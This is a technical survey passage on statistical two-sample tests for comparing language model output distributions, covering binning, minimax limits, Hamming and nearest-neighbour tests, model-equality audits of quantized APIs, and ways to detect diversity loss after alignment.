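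The constants can matter in practice. In *The Minimax Risk in Testing the Histogram of Discrete Distributions for Uniformity*, Kipnis (2023) estimates that with 100,000 categories and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, it takes about 40,000 draws to reduce the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates to 0.25, although the paper's formula for small samples gives about 26,000. Kipnis also shows that counting collisions alone is best only when there are far fewer draws than categories. With more draws, it helps to count the empty cells and the cells with one, two or three draws.

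Comparing two distributions is harder when both are unknown, because some outputs may be common in both. Suppose the models share some fairly common outputs and differ only in how they distribute the remaining probability over a vast number of rare ones. The common outputs produce many collisions within and between the samples, and random variation in these can hide the few collisions among the rare outputs. A researcher who knew the base model's probabilities could allow for the common outputs, but it is hard to tell which outputs are common from a sample alone. In Balakrishnan and Wasserman's simulations, with 200 draws from each distribution and 400 categories, the two-sample tests had clearly less power than a test that used the true probabilities of one distribution. The gap was widest for a pair of distributions built like the example above.

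The corrected chi-squared test by Chan and colleagues reaches the two-sample limit. Their proof uses a loose theoretical threshold, and Balakrishnan and Wasserman noted that the proof does not automatically extend to thresholds set by shuffling. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) largely closed this gap by proving that permutation tests with suitably weighted statistics can reach the same rate.

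### Fewer intervals on each axis

A researcher can use fewer than five intervals per axis as the number of axes grows. Wider intervals mean fewer cells and less noise, but differences between the two distributions within an interval average out. The best width depends on how quickly those differences can vary from place to place.

Ingster solved this problem for one axis and a known uniform distribution, and Arias-Castro and colleagues extended the solution to any number of axes and to two samples. They treat each output as a point in a $d$-dimensional cube, drawn from a smooth probability density. The number $s$ describes how smooth the density is. With $s=1$, the density can change only at a limited rate, and larger values mean smoother densities. The size of a difference, $\varepsilon$, is now the square root of the integral of the squared difference between the densities.

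A rough calculation gives the answer. With $\kappa$ intervals on each axis, binning can hide differences up to a size of about $\kappa^{-s}$. The grid has $\kappa^d$ cells, and random variation hides differences for which $\varepsilon^2$ is below about $\kappa^{d/2}/n$. Narrower intervals reduce the first problem and worsen the second, so the best choice makes the two limits equal:

$$\kappa^{-2s}=\frac{\kappa^{d/2}}{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \kappa= n^{2/(4s+d)},\qquad \varepsilon= n^{-2s/(4s+d)}$$

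The last expression is the minimax rate. It describes how fast the smallest reliably detectable difference shrinks as the sample grows, and it becomes slower with every axis. For $s=1$, the consequences are:

| Axes | Extra data needed to halve the detectable difference | Best number of intervals per axis with 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 times | 39 |
| 10 | 128 times | 3 |
| 100 | $2^{52}$ times, or about 4.5 quadrillion | 1 |

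With 10,000 outputs, the formula gives only one interval per axis once there are 23 or more axes. Every output from both models then falls in the same cell, so the statistic is always zero and the test cannot detect any difference. Smoother densities reduce the amount of data needed, but that amount still depends on the dimension. With $s=2$ and ten axes, halving the detectable difference takes about 23 times as much data, instead of 128 times.

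The best grid can also violate the usual rules about minimum expected counts. For example, dividing each of ten axes into three intervals gives 59,049 cells for 10,000 outputs per model. Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend setting the test's threshold by shuffling the model labels.

They prove that no test, with or without bins, can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, and that a chi-squared test with the right intervals attains it. A badly chosen grid can make the test perform much worse, but most of the difficulty comes from looking for an unspecified difference in many dimensions. If the outputs of both models lie on the same lower-dimensional surface within the cube, the $d$ in the formula is the dimension of that surface rather than the number of recorded features.

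The result also relies on the smoothness assumption. Balakrishnan and Wasserman explain that if the densities can vary arbitrarily fast, no test has useful power against all differences of a given size, even in one dimension. This is because, for any sample size, two distributions could differ in a pattern too fine for the sample to show.

### What "worst case" means

All these limits come from minimax theory, which concerns a test's worst-case error rate. This is its error rate on the pair of distributions, separated by at least $\varepsilon$, that it is least likely to distinguish. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case error rate that any test can achieve. Arias-Castro and colleagues measure error as the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, and show that every test has a worst-case error of at least ½ when $\varepsilon$ is below the minimax rate.

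In the proofs, the opponent scatters many small changes at random. Paninski pairs up the cells of a uniform distribution, then flips a coin for each pair to choose which cell's probability to raise, and lowers the other's by the same amount. No cell changes much, and the changes follow no pattern that a test could be designed to detect. The proof for smooth densities does the same with small bumps and dips throughout the cube.

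Post-training is unlikely to change a model's outputs in this way. The minimax rate describes how hard it is to guarantee detection of every possible change, so it does not imply that a simple change, such as all of a model's stories ending in weddings, is hard to detect.

The number of cells can also exaggerate the difficulty. When one distribution is known, the limit depends on how that distribution spreads its probability. Balakrishnan and Wasserman point out that if nearly all of it lies in $s$ cells, $s$ replaces $k$ in the formula. A base model that uses only 1,000 of the ten-axis grid's 9.8 million cells is therefore much easier to test than the full count suggests. The theory is less complete when both distributions are unknown, but concentration probably helps there too.

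The problem is much easier when a researcher can name the expected change in advance. If the hypothesis is that more of the aligned model's stories end in weddings, the test needs only two bins. The detectable difference then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times the data, however many other features the stories have. Many published tests for high-dimensional data are presented as achieving this faster rate. Arias-Castro and colleagues object that the rate holds only for one fixed direction of change at a time, which they find hard to justify when both distributions are unknown. Their objection has less force when the researcher has a specific hypothesis, but a test that only counts weddings will not detect other changes, such as all the stories being set at the seaside.

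## What happens when the test is run on whole passages of text?

The most direct experiment comes from research on whether companies serve the language model they advertise. A company that sells access to a model can save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, and its customers see only the text it produces. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected completions from original and altered versions of the same models and compared five statistics for telling the samples apart, three of which treat every distinct string as its own cell.

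Each simulated test used 25 prompts. Each prompt contained a random 100-character string from Wikipedia, in one of five languages, and an instruction to continue the paragraph. The models generated completions of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Each sample contained 250 completions, an average of ten per prompt. With the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, there are more than $5\times10^{256}$ possible pairs of prompt and completion.

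The altered models were either quantized to 16, 8 or 4 bits, or watermarked so that their word choices carry a hidden statistical pattern. Gao and colleagues set each threshold by drawing both samples from the full-precision model 1,000 times, so the results do not depend on the chi-squared approximation. They estimated power from 100 simulated tests at the 5% level, and repeated this for five models and ten sets of prompts.

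### One cell for every string

The chi-squared statistic in this study is the corrected version by Chan and colleagues. The second statistic, L1, adds up absolute differences. If the two models wrote string $j$ $M_j$ and $N_j$ times, in $n$ completions each, it equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j |M_j-N_j| \;=\; 2-\frac{2}{n}\sum_j \min(M_j,N_j)$$

so it depends only on strings that both models wrote. The third, the exact-match kernel, compares the share of identical pairs within the samples with the share between them, and is almost the same as Plunkett and Park's statistic. All three need repeated strings to work.

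Gao and colleagues kept the sample size fixed and varied completion length from 1 to 50 tokens. The power of the classical tests rose slightly between 1 and 5 tokens, then fell sharply.

A rough calculation shows why. Each sample contains about 1,245 pairs of completions that answer the same prompt. If two completions that have matched so far also match on the next token half the time, the expected number of identical pairs is about 39 after 5 tokens, 1 after 10, and one trillionth after 50. Five tokens reveal more about a model than one does, and still leave plenty of repeats to count.

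The table shows the power of the exact-match kernel and of a kernel that counts partial matches, for Llama 3 8B at 50 tokens. The last column is the false-positive rate.

| Prompts | Kernel | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Exact match | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Wikipedia | Partial match | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Code | Exact match | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
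| Code | Partial match | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Even the power of 0.04 to 0.05 on Wikipedia prompts is probably an artefact. For each simulated test, Gao and colleagues drew completions with replacement from a stored pool instead of generating new text. The pool held 15,000 completions per prompt for the full-precision model and 5,000 for each altered version, so a sample sometimes included the same stored text twice. On average, this happens 0.08 times in a full-precision sample and 0.25 times in an altered one. If no two stored texts were identical, these repeats alone would produce a power of about 0.04 and a false-positive rate of about 0.01, which match the published figures. With new text, the exact-match test would have had practically no power.

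### Why exact matching did better on code

The code prompts came from HumanEval, whose short Python functions leave fewer sensible ways to continue. The obvious explanation for the higher power is that outputs repeat more often, and three pieces of evidence support it.

Accidental repeats would give a power of about 0.03 on the 20 code prompts, far below the reported 0.16 to 0.77. The false-positive rate also reached its nominal 5%, which is hard to achieve with a statistic that is nearly always zero. The alterations did not generally affect code more, either. The partial-match kernel detected 8-bit quantization less often on code than on Wikipedia prompts, while the exact-match kernel detected it more often.

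For 4-bit quantization, the size of the change may have mattered too. The 4-bit model solved none of the coding problems, whereas the full-precision model solved 17%. On chat prompts, the exact-match kernel had a power of 0.48 against the 4-bit model but at most 0.07 against the other two alterations, which suggests that the 4-bit model repeated itself. The 4-bit version of the related Llama 3.1 8B answered some coding prompts with a single word and a row of exclamation marks. Exact matching can therefore detect a collapse severe enough to produce identical text. Gao and colleagues do not report how often strings repeated, but the repeats could be counted from the roughly 1.1 million completions they released.

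### Counting partial matches

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average score within each sample with the average score between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z)$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from one model, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent answers from the other. Gao and colleagues score only pairs that answer the same prompt, so the test is stratified by prompt. Their best kernel, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions where two completions have the same token. If each word is one token, "The cat slept on the mat" and "The dog slept on the rug" score 4 out of 6, whereas exact matching scores them 0.

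With 1,245 pairs and 50 positions, each sample gives about 62,000 comparisons, and many of them match because some words are common. Let $P_i(v)$ and $Q_i(v)$ be the probabilities that the two models put token $v$ at position $i$. The Hamming kernel then gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{v}\big(P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\big)^2$$

The Hamming test is thus also a binned test. For each prompt, it compares 50 histograms of about 128,000 bins each instead of one histogram with $128{,}000^{50}$ bins. Most of the bins in the 50 histograms are almost never used.

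At ten completions per prompt, its median power across the alterations was 77.4% for Llama 3 8B, which was a favourable case. Its power to detect 8-bit quantization was 30% for Mistral 7B, 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 6% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. It was 100% for the two 70B Llama models, but the published samples from one of them are so garbled that a reader could spot the difference.

Partial matching also loses power in higher dimensions, though more slowly. When Gao and colleagues compared texts character by character across 1,000 characters, the power figures for Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia prompts fell from 1.00, 0.93 and 0.79 to 0.62, 0.38 and 0.30. With five times as many completions, all three rose to at least 0.96.

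Not every kernel that allows partial matches helps. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Its power on Llama 3 8B was at most 0.16, probably because it scores a pair as $e^{-\text{distance}}$. Two texts ten edits apart therefore score 0.00005, almost the same as no match.

### What the Hamming kernel misses

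The Hamming kernel cannot detect changes in how words combine. Suppose one model writes "red car" or "blue boat" and another writes "red boat" or "blue car", each half the time. The two models have identical word histograms at both positions, so the MMD is zero.

The kernel is also overly sensitive to shifts in position, because one extra token at the start misaligns everything after it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a Hamming test rejected one company's version of Mistral 7B in every trial. The company's system was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored it, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

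The classical tests outperformed the Hamming test in one comparison, between 16-bit and full-precision (32-bit) weights. As the samples grew towards 100 completions per prompt, the classical tests could reach perfect power, while the Hamming test improved slowly. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two precisions differ in ways the Hamming kernel does not capture.

Drawing samples from stored pools could also explain the result. With 100 completions per prompt, two samples from the full-precision pool share a stored text about 17 times, and repeats within the two samples are about as frequent. A full-precision sample and a 16-bit sample come from separate pools, so they share no stored texts, but each repeats some of its own by chance, about 33 times in total. An exact-match test would therefore reject nearly every time, even if the two models were identical. The false-positive checks would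 not have revealed this, because they drew both samples from the same pool. The advantage of exact matching here needs to be confirmed with newly generated text.

### The nearest thing to a test of diversity loss

Gao and colleagues also changed the temperature, which is the closest they come to reducing diversity deliberately. The Hamming test detected the large difference between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0 in every run, for all three models. They do not report how the classical tests did. The Hamming test also detected a rise to 1.5 at least 97% of the time, so a rejection alone doesn't show whether diversity fell or rose.

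Gao and colleagues' audit of commercial services in summer 2024 may have caught a real loss of variety. It flagged 11 of 31 services, and the versions of Llama sold by the company Perplexity failed every test. For one prompt about a book of interviews, all three published completions from Perplexity's version gave the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988. Of the three from the original weights, two differed from each other in both publisher and date, and the third gave neither. The team suspected stored answers or an incorrectly implemented temperature.

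The study used only models that had already been through instruction tuning, so it does not compare a base model with an aligned one. The alterations were quantization, watermarking, further fine-tuning and replacement by another model, and did not include preference tuning.

The fine-tuning experiment suggests that a Hamming test would have ample power to distinguish a base model from its aligned version. After only 42 training steps at a very low learning rate, the test detected the change in Llama 3 8B more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Post-training involves far more steps, so the test would probably reject for almost any pair of base and aligned models. It might do so only because the aligned model opens its answers differently.

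### Classifiers and ranks

Another way to avoid sparse cells is to train a classifier to tell which model wrote a text. If the two distributions are the same, its accuracy on new texts should be close to 50%. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 texts from each version of four models. Accuracy in telling full-precision from quantized versions stayed within 1.7 points of 50%, although the same method had reached about 98% on texts from different models in earlier work. They also found that the Hamming test's power stayed below 0.2 against 8-bit versions of smaller models, so Gao and colleagues' 0.79 for Llama 3 8B is not typical.

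Zhu and colleagues reduce each answer to one number. For each of 100 prompts, they take one answer from the model under test and 100 from a reference model. They score every answer by how highly the reference model ranked its tokens, and find where the tested answer falls among the 100. If the models are the same, these positions are uniformly distributed. They measured power when the quantized model wrote anywhere from none to all of the answers, and averaged the results:

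| Quantized model | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Neither test scored above 0.16 against 8-bit versions. The rank test needs no bins, but it requires the reference model's token probabilities and misses any change that leaves the distribution of scores the same.

### Nearest neighbours

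Embeddings allow comparisons by meaning as well as wording. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, compares two sets of outputs by the similarity of their embeddings and gets its p-value by shuffling labels. Nearest-neighbour tests use only information about which texts are closest to each other. Every text has a nearest neighbour, even if no two texts are alike, so there are no empty cells.

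The statistician Norbert Henze proposed a test of this kind in 1988 that pools the samples and counts the points whose nearest neighbour comes from the same sample. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) count such points in only one sample, the reference sample. With 250 points in each sample and one neighbour per point, chance alone gives a count of about 125.

One comparison of the tests used artificial data from normal distributions with up to 2,500 dimensions. When the means differed, a kernel test and a classical test of means did best. When the second sample had a larger variance, ASK-NN did best and the kernel test came close, while Henze's test lost almost all its power.

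The geometry of high dimensions explains that failure. Suppose the reference sample has variance 1 and the other sample has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Typical squared distances are then $2d$ between two reference points, $(1+\sigma^2)d$ between points from different samples, and $2\sigma^2d$ between two points from the other sample. When $\sigma$ is clearly above 1, nearly every point's nearest neighbour is a reference point. All 250 reference points have a nearest neighbour from their own sample, and none of the other points do. Henze's total is 250, almost exactly what chance would give, while the ASK-NN count doubles from 125 to 250.

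A researcher looking for diversity loss should use the aligned model's outputs as the reference sample. If the base model's varied outputs are the reference and the aligned model's outputs are tightly clustered, the same geometry pushes the ASK-NN count towards zero. ASK-NN rejects only when the count is high, so it would miss the change. The effect would probably be weaker for text embeddings, which vary in far fewer directions than this artificial data.

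Zakharov and colleagues compared embeddings of abstracts written by people with embeddings of abstracts written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Most of the tests, including ASK-NN, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. ASK-NN's theoretical threshold gave unreliable false-positive rates on these embeddings, but shuffling the labels corrected them.

### Asking for less text

Several auditing methods from 2026 avoid long passages. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks only at the first output token. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely, because a tiny change in the weights can then change which one ranks first. Accuracy is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. At about $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring, the method scored 0.90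 and the Hamming test 0.61. The Hamming test reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) distinguished most of 165 models using one-word answers to ten simple requests in four languages. At the threshold where false alarms and misses were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time. Such methods are good at detecting that a model has changed, but one-word answers, such as a model's favourite number, reveal little about how varied its stories are.

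*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the exact-match kernel to a model's choice among a few equivalent software tools instead of to text. With 20 situations, 50 answers to each and typically four to six possible outcomes, there were enough answers to fill the cells, and the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. The Hamming test on text also distinguished them all. But when a provider added its own instructions before the user's request without changing the model, the text changed, and the Hamming test rejected 67% of the time, compared with 7% for the test on tool choices.

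## Can a better choice of bins restore the test?

Better bins can restore the test's power, because a researcher can divide even a vast space of texts into a few well-filled bins. The test then detects only differences in how often the two models' texts fall into each bin, so its power depends on whether the bins separate what one model writes from what the other writes.

### Cells around reference points

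One approach builds the cells out of the outputs themselves. Lemos, Sharief and colleagues (2024), in *PQMass*, describe a method that works for any data with a distance between items:

1. Choose the number of cells, say 100. Draw 50 outputs at random from each sample to serve as reference points, and remove them from the samples.
2. Assign every remaining output to its nearest reference point. The outputs nearest to the same point form one cell.
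3. Count each model's outputs in each cell and run Pearson's test with 99 degrees of freedom.

The reference points must be removed from the data before counting, because the test assumes that the cells do not depend on the outputs it counts. Every output is closest to itself, so a reference point left in the data would always fall in its own cell. Removing 50 outputs per model discards only 1% of the data when each model has 5,000 outputs, but a quarter of it when each has 200.

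With this method, the researcher chooses the number of cells, regardless of the number of dimensions. A grid with two intervals on each of 100 axes would have about $10^{30}$ cells. To check for false positives, Lemos and colleagues drew both samples from the same mixture of 20 normal distributions in 100 dimensions and repeated this 16,384 times. The statistic followed the chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, and the fit improved with larger samples.

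They then tested whether the method detects a missing cluster. One sample of 5,000 came from a mixture of ten equally common normal distributions, and the other came from the same mixture with one of them left out. The statistic stayed clearly higher than it was for identical distributions as the number of dimensions grew, while two rival measures became noisier. This case is easy, however. By a rough calculation, if no cell mixed the missing cluster with the others, the statistic would average about 620, against a 5% threshold of 123. With 200 outputs from each model, the missing cluster would add at most 16 to the statistic, about as much as chance variation.

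Lemos and colleagues ran a harder experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made two sets of 24,000 images from eight of the classes, then replaced some images in one set with pictures of trucks. The table compares the average statistic over 100 cells with the average we would expect if every cell held either only trucks or no trucks.

| Trucks in one set | Average statistic | With perfect separation |
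|---|---|---|
| none | 100.4 | 99 |
| 0.625% | 104.0 | 250 |
| 1.25% | 114.7 | 400 |
| 2.5% | 144.8 | 705 |
| 12.5% | 778.9 | 3,290 |

At 1.25%, or 300 trucks, the average statistic is still below the threshold of 123, and a single run would reject only about 30% of the time. At 2.5%, it would reject nearly 90% of the time. The cells capture only a small part of the signal because the distance compares images pixel by pixel, and many trucks land in cells with cars or aeroplanes. Someone who knew to count trucks would have needed only six, since six in one set and none in the other gives a p-value of 0.03.

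Any one set of reference points may divide the space badly, so Lemos and colleagues recommend repeating the test with new ones. Repeated results from the same samples are not independent, and their average does not follow the chi-squared distribution. A permutation test solves this by comparing the average with the averages obtained after shuffling the sample labels. In one example, 1,000 draws came from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions and 1,000 from the same distribution stretched by 10%. The average statistic was unremarkable for a chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, but the permutation test rejected the null hypothesis. Averaging removes much of the variation due to the choice of cells, so the permutation test can detect a smaller excess.

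### What large cells hide

These results are consistent with the worst-case limits on testing in many dimensions. A missing cluster that was well separated from the rest leaves a whole region empty, so almost any cells of moderate size will show the gap. In the worst cases, many small increases and decreases are scattered among each other, and large cells average them out.

Suppose each model writes 200 stories, half set at sea and half in the mountains. The base model's sea stories split evenly between storms and pirates, and its mountain stories between climbers and hermits. The aligned model writes only about storms and climbers. With one bin for the sea and one for the mountains, both models have 100 stories in each bin, and the chi-squared statistic is zero. With one bin for each of the four subjects, the base model's counts are 50, 50, 50 and 50, the aligned model's are 100, 0, 100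 and 0, and the statistic is 133 on 3 degrees of freedom.

Large bins rarely hide a difference completely, but they can hide most of it. Suppose a base model has 10,000 equally common subjects and an aligned model has lost a random half of them. With one bin per subject and a permutation test, about 800 outputs from each model give 80% power, even though most bins are empty. If the researcher instead merges the subjects at random into 100 bins of 100, the aligned model keeps about 50 subjects in each bin, give or take 5, so the probability of a typical bin changes by only about 10%. The same power then requires about 8,000 outputs from each model, ten times as many, even though the bins are much better filled.

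Lemos and colleagues prove that if two smooth distributions differ, they have some chance of assigning different probabilities to even two random cells, and that this chance approaches 1 as the number of cells grows. The theorem does not specify how large the difference in probabilities will be, so a researcher cannot use it to estimate how many outputs they would need to detect that difference.

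The choice of distance matters as much as the number of cells. When Lemos and colleagues stretched one of two identical 100-dimensional distributions by 8%, the test missed the change if it used cosine distance, which ignores the length of a vector. When they rotated the distribution slightly instead, cosine was among the most sensitive distances. For images from the generator LOGAN, switching from distances between pixels to distances between an image classifier's features raised the statistic from 713 to 5,750. For another generator, ACGAN-Mod, the same switch lowered it from 12,407 to 7,891.

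They acknowledge that it is hard to choose a meaningful distance for natural language. They used edit distance successfully on protein sequences, but it would place two stories far apart if they told the same plot in different words. Embeddings are the obvious alternative, but the distances between them depend on what their developers trained them to treat as similar.

### Splitting bins step by step

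A researcher can start with very few bins and keep splitting them. Regol and Coates do this to evaluate models on artificial data with 10 billion possible sequences, whose true probabilities they know because they designed the data. Their first bins group sequences with nearly equal probabilities. They then pick a bin at random, split it in half at random, measure the total variation distance between the model and the true distribution again, and repeat.

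With $k$ bins and $m$ samples, the measured distance is within

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}},\ \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}\right\}$$

of the true distance between the binned distributions, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100,000 samples, seven bins and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.009. For 10,000 bins it is 0.32, which is useless for most purposes.

Binning makes the estimate more precise, but the binned distance can be much smaller than the real one. In one experiment, Regol and Coates distorted the true distribution in two ways, both by a total variation distance of 0.10. With seven bins, the measured distances were 0.050 and 0.015. Sequences that a model produces too often can share a bin with sequences it produces too rarely, and the errors then cancel. So the model that looks closer to the true distribution in the binned comparison may actually be further from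 it.

Splitting the bins repeatedly can sometimes show that they hide differences. The first distortion measured 0.050 with either five or eight bins, but the second rose from 0.006 with five to 0.019 with eight, which suggests that finer bins would reveal more. A researcher comparing a base model with an aligned one could run the same check with nested categories, such as genre, then subject, then plot.

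Regol and Coates also check for over-concentration by comparing the probability a model gives to the most likely bin with the correct value. This comes close to measuring diversity loss, but it requires a known true distribution. For language models, the nearest substitute is an open base model, which can supply the probability of any text. One could use the base model to score every output from both models, then bin the outputs by score. These bins would show whether the aligned model has moved towards text that the base model already considered likely, but not whether all of that text was about a single topic, such as weddings.

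### Trying several bin sizes at once

The best bin width depends on how fine the differences are, which nobody knows in advance. The statistician Yuri Ingster proposed running the chi-squared test at a range of widths and correcting for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests, so with two widths each test must be significant at 2.5% instead of 5%.

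Arias-Castro and colleagues extend this multiscale test to two samples and any number of axes. They start with 2 intervals per axis and keep doubling up to a limit of about $n^{2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of outputs per model and $d$ is the number of axes. With 10,000 outputs per model, only the grids with 2 and 4 intervals per axis fall within this limit at ten axes, and no grid does at 27 or more.

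The test loses fairly little sensitivity when the right bin width is unknown. In the proof by Arias-Castro and colleagues, the smallest detectable difference grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$, about 3 for 10,000 outputs. In Ingster's sharper result, for a single axis and a known distribution, the loss is equivalent to discarding about a third of a sample of this size, ignoring constants. A permutation test can replace the Bonferroni correction. The researcher compares the smallest p-value over all the grids with the smallest p-value after each shuffle.

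The multiscale test can also adapt to a low intrinsic dimension. If points in a 100-dimensional cube all lie on a curved two-dimensional sheet, halving the cell width multiplies the number of occupied cells by about 4, rather than by $2^{100}$. With the right width, the test performs as it would in two dimensions, even if the researcher does not know where the sheet is. A researcher who tries several widths, including fine enough ones, does not need to know the sheet's dimension either.

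Arias-Castro and colleagues assume that both samples lie on the same sheet. They do not cover samples on two different sheets, which they suspect need more specialised tests. An aligned model's outputs might well lie on a different sheet from the base model's if they vary in fewer ways.

### How many dimensions does text have?

Text embeddings have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than coordinates. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia with several models, some of which produce 4,096 coordinates. They estimated the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each text and its two nearest neighbours. The ratio of these distances indicates the dimension because the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first about half the time in one dimension, but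 only about once in a thousand times in ten dimensions.

The estimates ranged from 11 to 81, depending on the instruction given to the embedding model with the text. Instructions to prepare for clustering gave values between 11 and 26, while instructions to prepare for judging similarity gave 33 to 42. For two of the models, the first eight coordinates classified texts, for example as positive or negative reviews, almost as well as the full embedding. Dropping coordinates hurt performance more on tasks that depend on fine-grained similarity.

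Answers to a single prompt should vary less than Wikipedia text does. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) comes closer to the single-prompt case. For each of three medical abstracts, it had a language model write 3,000 variants, embedded them in 768 coordinates, and counted how many directions accounted for 80% of the variation. The count ranged from 4 to 32 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 10 to 21 for Mistral 7B, depending on the temperature.

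The two sets of figures measure different things. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that estimates are sensitive to the embedding model and that different estimators are not directly comparable. The 80% rule could also discard the directions in which two models differ.

Even so, we can use the figures to estimate roughly what a grid could achieve if it followed the surface on which the texts lie. For densities of the roughest kind considered earlier ($s=1$), halving the detectable difference takes $2^{(4+d)/2}$ times the data, which is 16 times for 4 dimensions, about 4,000 times for 20, and about 260,000 times for 32. With 10,000 outputs and 20 dimensions, the best grid has only two intervals per axis. Such a grid would therefore make the test usable if the intrinsic dimension is near the bottom of the measured range, but would help little if it is near the top.

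### Clusters and judged equivalence

Researchers can also bin texts by meaning instead of dividing the space evenly. *MAUVE* (2021) introduced a widely used score for the gap between machine-written and human-written text. The method converts both sets of texts into embeddings, pools them, and groups them with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moving each centre to the average of its points. It then compares the two histograms over the clusters, using 500 clusters by default. With too few clusters, the distributions look closer than they are, and with too many, most clusters are empty and all distributions look equally far apart.

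According to *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), the number of clusters should grow in proportion to the cube root of the sample size to balance these two errors. Ignoring constants, that means about 6 clusters for 200 texts and 22 for 10,000. MAUVE is a score, not a significance test, but its clusters of pooled texts can serve as bins for a permutation test.

Clusters of embeddings may reflect length or tone as much as subject. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) instead puts two answers in different classes if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore belong to the same class.

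The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To sort a new answer, the program compares it with one random member of each existing class and puts it in the first class whose member the classifier labels as equivalent. If there is no match, the answer starts a new class. By this count, ten answers from GPT-4o fell into 2.9 classes on average, and ten from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B fell into 6.7. All 20 models in the study had been aligned, so these numbers do not measure the effect of alignment.

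Equivalence also means different things in different domains. The classifier had learned from creative and open-ended prompts, so *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) had to train another to compare solutions to maths problems. The paper instructs a language model judge to decide whether the second answer offers substantially new or different information, which is not quite the same as being useful to a reader.

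### When the sorting goes wrong

On the 100 pairs held back for testing, the classifier from Zhang and colleagues agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. With so few pairs, its real accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%.

Errors accumulate because the program compares each new answer once with every existing class. Suppose the classifier wrongly matches one in five pairs of different answers, independently each time. Once there are ten classes, an answer that differs from all of them has an 11% chance of starting a new one. If a model gave 200 different answers, the program would sort them into about 17 classes. These errors matter less for sets of ten answers, the size for which Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure.

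The classes also depend on the order in which the answers are sorted, because the classifier may label A equivalent to B, and B to C, but not A to C. If the program sorts all the base model's answers before the aligned model's, base answers will start most of the classes, and identical models can look different. Shuffling the two models' answers together before sorting them avoids this.

Sorting errors do not cause false positives as long as the sorter isn't told which model wrote each text. Two identical models produce the same texts with the same probabilities, so the sorter makes the same mistakes at the same rates for both. The errors do reduce the test's power. With two bins and a 20% error rate in each direction, a difference of 10 percentage points between the models shrinks to 6, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many outputs.

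A worse problem arises when the classifier makes more mistakes on one model's texts. Suppose half of each model's stories end happily. The classifier labels the aligned model's polished stories correctly, but misreads a fifth of the base model's happy endings because the writing is confused. With 1,000 stories from each model, it counts 500 happy endings for the aligned model and 400 for the base model. The statistic is 20.2 on 1 degree of freedom, with a p-value below 0.00001. This result reflects a real difference in how clearly the models write, but they write happy endings equally often. A researcher can guard against this error by labeling some stories from each model by hand and checking the classifier's error rates for each model separately.

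### Bins that follow the data

Bin boundaries can be chosen from the data. *Evaluation of Categorical Generative Models* (Regol, Kroon and Coates, 2022), which presented an earlier version of the splitting method, chose the bins that made the measured distance as large as possible. Within each group of equally likely sequences, it separated those the model had produced too often from those the model had produced too rarely. It then ran its test on the same samples it had used to choose the bins.

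Choosing bins from the same samples being tested can make identical models look different. For example, two identical models might write 200 stories each, all 400 of them different. If one bin holds every story that is more frequent in the first sample, and another holds every story that is more frequent in the second, the counts are 200 and 0 against 0 and 200. The statistic is then 400 on 1 degree of freedom, the largest value possible. Regol, Kroon and Coates wanted to rank models, and they ranked artificial models more accurately with their bins than with random bins. To test significance, though, the procedure needs a fresh sample, or a permutation test that chooses the bins again after every shuffle. The later version by Regol and Coates splits the bins at random instead.

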